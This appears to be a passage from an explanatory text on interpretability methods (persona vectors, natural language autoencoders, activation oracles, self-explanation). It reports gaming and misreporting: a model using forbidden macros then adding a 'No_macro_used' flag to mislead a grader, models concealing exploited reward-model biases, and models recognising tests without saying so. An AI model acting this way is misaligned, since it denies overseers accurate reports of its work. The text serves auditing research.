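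Explanations from activations still depend on words. A persona vector is built from someone's description of a trait, so a different description of "evil" would produce different examples and a different vector. A dictionary feature is named after it is found, and the evidence can support more than one name. Wang and colleagues call their main feature the "toxic persona", while OpenAI calls it the "misaligned persona" in its summary of the same research. For the feature that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found, GPT-5 summarised the most activating texts as "long-form political argumentation", but described the steered answers as aggressive and incendiary. The researchers named the feature "provocative", but an analyst who had seen only the texts might have named it "politics". If a model translated activations into sentences, nobody would have to choose a label by hand, but the sentences would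 still need testing.

A direction also covers only part of a character. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Researchers can cover more by combining directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that computed ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each scale, and controlled several traits at once by adding vectors together. But researchers still have to think of each trait. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the main directions that separated hundreds of roles accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure.

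Steering can put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Saini and colleagues found about 50 active dictionary features per word fragment in normal use, and more than 150 when they added a steering vector. Behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. OpenAI notes that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", because the answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. Resetting a direction to its ordinary value, as Blank and colleagues did, therefore gives better evidence about normal behaviour than adding a large vector. Adding a vector also has the same weakness as a plug-in test, since several different features can each make a model malicious.

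Feature dictionaries have gaps as well. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on one layer of the base model, using pre-training text, so it may lack features for things that arise in post-training or in other layers. When they trained GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, the resulting models gave some incoherent and misaligned replies, but the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. An auditor watching only that feature could have missed the problem, which the researchers think came from a different process.

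The researchers also knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million. An auditor using that ranking would still have to examine dozens of features and recognise which one mattered.

Even a perfect dictionary of features wouldn't fully explain the short-answer model. A feature that becomes active near the end of a reply might explain how the model stops after three sentences, but researchers would still need the training records to learn about the length penalty.

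| | Text-level explanation | Internal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it claims | A sentence states a trait, a reason, or an instruction that would produce the behaviour | A direction or feature in the activations helps to produce the behaviour |
| How researchers test it | Forecast new replies, put the text in a prompt, or delete parts of a prompt that was really there | Measure the direction, then add it, remove it or reset it to its normal value |
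| Coverage | Can combine many traits and conditions, but may be vague or contain invented details | Usually one trait or contrast at a time, in chosen layers |
| Access needed | Often only the ability to prompt the model; some searches also need its weights | The model's activations and a way to change them; a feature dictionary also takes extensive training |
| Typical failure | A convincing or effective text that names the wrong cause | A direction that changes the behaviour but has a misleading label, or an effect that appears only in abnormal states |

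## Can a model's internal activity be put into words faithfully?

Researchers can have a language model describe activations in words instead of labelling directions and features by hand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in it, though the description could still be false.

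### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Here the compressed form is text. The method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses three copies of a model:

1. The target model processes ordinary text, and researchers record an activation *h* from one of its layers. This copy never changes.
2. The verbaliser receives *h* in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
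3. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs *ĥ*, its estimate of *h*.

Training reduces the reconstruction error,

L = average of |h − ĥ|²,

where |h − ĥ|² is the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − m|²),

where *m* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

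Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, so their average, L, is 0.14. The FVE is 1 − 0.14 ÷ 0.5 = 0.72.

The reconstructor learns by gradual correction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

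The loss does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. One passage about Korean history broke off after "Jos", and Claude noted in its summary that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed.

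The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. Claude writes the summaries without access to any activations, so the verbaliser starts by imitating guesses about their contents.

### What the descriptions have revealed

The researchers edited a description to test whether it identified a cause of the model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted the original result from the edited one. They used this difference to steer the model at the line break. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse"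 or "house". Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

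Descriptions can also help researchers find the cause of a behaviour in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the descriptions had referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and hardly mentioned any others. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

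In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. The descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading a grader, which its written output never mentioned. If the short-answer model had learned that graders prefer brevity, a similar description could lead investigators to the length penalty.

The researchers also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. The model had learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these odd habits without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new method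 and less than 3% of the time without it. The descriptions helped the auditor identify the motive but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found, the reverse of the result for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter.

The audit also depended on reading the right layer. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the auditor could search the pre-training documents, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the descriptions did not help further.

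Finally, the researchers looked for signs that Claude had recognised a test without mentioning it, and found them in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually thought, but the rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. More realistic test prompts also tended to lower it. In a blackmail test, the model mentioned a possible test in its own writing more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long reply. The measure is therefore better for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model recognises a test.

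### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions contain many confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that Opus 4.6's verbaliser made about ordinary passages and check each claim against its passage. This table shows how often the passages supported each type of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The passage concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
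| Named entity | The passage mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The passage contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one claim about a passage on Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby points were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and checking them by other methods.

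Deleting true claims from a description also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. In principle, this offers a way to detect false claims automatically, but the pattern was too noisy to be reliable for individual claims.

These checks apply only to claims about the passage, which anyone can read. Claims about the model's plans or suspicions might be more accurate, because that information may be more prominent in the activation. They might also be less accurate, because Claude's summaries gave the verbaliser no reliable examples of them.

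### An autoencoder trained on false statements

In August 2026, another team tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's summaries. They used Anthropic's published code with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. With ordinary summaries, their autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version.

The researchers first ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it from every description within the first 100 of 780 rounds. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used some of the limited space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

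The team then asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in its summaries, a bias that should have been harder to remove. One summary compared a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds of training, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it. Training can therefore remove some of the biases the summaries introduce.

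In the third experiment, which had a more troubling result, the team told Claude to identify the features that mattered in each passage and then write something related but completely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The team then compared the resulting autoencoder with the ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in their descriptions of 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit for half-true claims.

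| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor read Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true in the finished autoencoder | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder trained on false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although the team classed 99.3% of its claims about the passage as false or nonsensical. Reinforcement learning made the descriptions from the autoencoder trained on false summaries slightly more accurate, but made those from the ordinary one much less accurate.

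The rates may be different for larger models. The ordinary descriptions in this test were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, where even specific details were right 24% of the time, although Opus 4.6's autoencoder produced worse reconstructions, with an FVE of only 0.61. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

The team also couldn't prove that the false statements misdescribed the activations, because nobody knows exactly what an activation represents. If Qwen had processed a passage about baking as if it were about dogs, a description that mentioned dogs would accurately describe the model's activations despite being wrong about the passage. But such errors could hardly account for 99.3% of the claims.

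### How false text can carry information

One of the team's two explanations is that a few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. For example, one passage about exercise equipment stopped mid-word, at "exer", and both autoencoders quoted this fragment correctly but invented most of the other details. Earlier research had found that removing the last paragraph of a description, which covers the end of the passage, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs has little effect. When the team trained an autoencoder on these last paragraphs alone, it reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.67.

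False statements can also work as a code. Suppose a verbaliser describes every passage about dogs as a cake recipe and every passage about ships as a tax form. A reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to turn "cake recipe" into the activation for dogs. The loss compares only the original and rebuilt activations, so it doesn't penalise this code. A real verbaliser's false statements would be less regular, but they may still vary with the passage in ways a reconstructor can learn, much as a teacher model's random numbers can carry its preference for cats.

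Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the descriptions' information doesn't depend mainly on exact wording. However, this test wouldn't detect the code in the invented example, because a French translation of "cake recipe" still means a cake recipe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests the content more directly by flipping individual claims and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It describes a case where the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

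*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* concludes that reconstruction shows whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A text can do this without describing the activation, just as a shelf number can identify a library book without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at extracting facts from the same activations.

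The underdetermination problem therefore applies here too. In a quick follow-up, a member of the August team trained an autoencoder to quote the passage instead of describing it. It mostly produced imitations with invented content, yet its FVE was also 0.67.

### Rewarding true claims

One remedy is to reward accuracy as well as reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, a passage about an event run by a Korean language programme was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50 rounds worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

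The judge could check claims only against the passage and the model's likely continuations of it. It was instructed to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, so the reward doesn't directly improve those claims, which are the ones researchers most want to trust.

Longer training didn't reliably help either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds, but scores on two of them later declined while reconstruction continued to improve. One of these two tests measured whether a description mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing down any steps. Such information may help an auditor but contribute little to the reconstruction, in which case training would tend to replace it with something else.

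### Asking questions about activations

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers they already know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this with about a million examples of three kinds. The model answered questions about a system prompt using activations from the conversation, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive, and predicted the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

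The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets that the oracles had never encountered. Twenty models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used model internals. On another task, in which a model secretly followed an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder to describe how a secret-keeping model's activations differed from those of its original version. They recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

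Researchers can ask an oracle a precise question, whereas an autoencoder may never mention the subject they care about. But the question can suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can guess from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. In one case, an oracle asked to explain an answer about bypassing electronic locks invented a theory about memorable brand names.

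*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. But some of the poor scores arose because some oracles answer "No" to most yes-or-no questions, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle was right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Yet it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic example than for the non-sycophantic one in 83% of pairs, so its probabilities contained useful information.

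Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce false answers. They asked the oracle for a secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer, but 94.3% of those answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter. The filter would still accept wrong answers caused by a consistent bias.

### Do the descriptions add anything to the input text?

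In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether the descriptions reveal anything the verbaliser couldn't get from other sources. A correct description might come from the target model's activations, but the verbaliser might also recover the input text and base the description on that, or use its own general knowledge.

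One study tested two earlier methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. One method inserts an activation into a model with no extra training, and the other first trains the model that puts the activation into words, called the verbaliser. The baseline was the same kind of model, given the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained verbaliser and the baseline both answered 64% of questions correctly, and the untrained method answered 38%. With a Ministral model, the baseline answered 68% correctly and the trained verbaliser 61%.

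The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the target model's activations. Answers based only on this reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained verbaliser's on most tasks. A verbaliser could therefore succeed on these questions by recovering the input text, which the researchers already had.

For a stricter test, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people and gave the verbaliser activations from text that named a person. When attributes such as nationality matched what the names suggested, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that the names no longer predicted them, its accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up countries and foods, it got nothing right.

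They then reversed the setup by training the verbaliser, but not the target model, on the invented people. A faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report, but this one still gave the correct attributes in 12–45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Its descriptions of the target therefore contained information from its own training.

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test. With more varied training, oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained model. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Verbalisers can therefore convey information from the target model that the input doesn't contain, although their success rates on the shuffled test are low. The secret words are further evidence of this, because they didn't appear in the input either.

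The concern also applies to Anthropic's audit. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained information about the fictitious Oxford study. Its mentions of reward models might have come mostly from those weights rather than from the activations it was given. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned biased reward models, its descriptions would be poor evidence about the misaligned model.

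A description of a model's activations can reveal something that the model doesn't report, even when all the information comes from the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. With almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 read only the text and did much better than Qwen did with either, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. The strongest available model reading the transcript is therefore a fairer baseline for auditors than the target model.

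The descriptions seem less informative about what would have changed an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a mark beside a wrong option, and tested whether a description could show that the mark had caused the error. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the autoencoder helped. They cite a later study by Karvonen and others, which used several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. These methods did no better than reading the transcript. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt.

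### Training models to explain their own computations

Researchers can also train directly on questions of this kind by running the experiments first. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three tasks with measurable answers:

- **Describing features.** The explainer receives a feature from a dictionary and describes the texts that activate it.
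- **Predicting activation patching.** The explainer predicts whether and how activations copied from one sentence into another change the output.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** A multiple-choice question includes a line such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts what the model would answer without it.

An explainer is a copy of either the target or another model, trained on tens of thousands of such examples. The target stays fixed, which avoids the problem in *Strangers to Themselves*, where training on self-reports changed the behaviour those reports described. This table shows how often explainers for Qwen3-8B predicted the complete result correctly.

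| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, which fits earlier findings that models don't mention such hints in their reasoning. Training therefore made a large difference. A model also learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it from the same examples. This is better evidence of privileged access than the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, where the outside model had seen only one answer.

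A model's close relatives can have nearly the same advantage in describing its features, however. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features. On the same features, the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 scored 77.1, differences small enough to be chance. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. An explainer seems to do well when its activations resemble the target's.

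Similarity also reduced the amount of training needed. After training on 0.8% of the available features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score at describing its own features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score at describing Llama's.

These explanations have a clearer link to causes than an autoencoder's descriptions, because the correct answer for patching or removing a hint comes from intervening on the model. However, they cover a narrower range of questions, because researchers can train an explainer only on questions that an experiment can answer.
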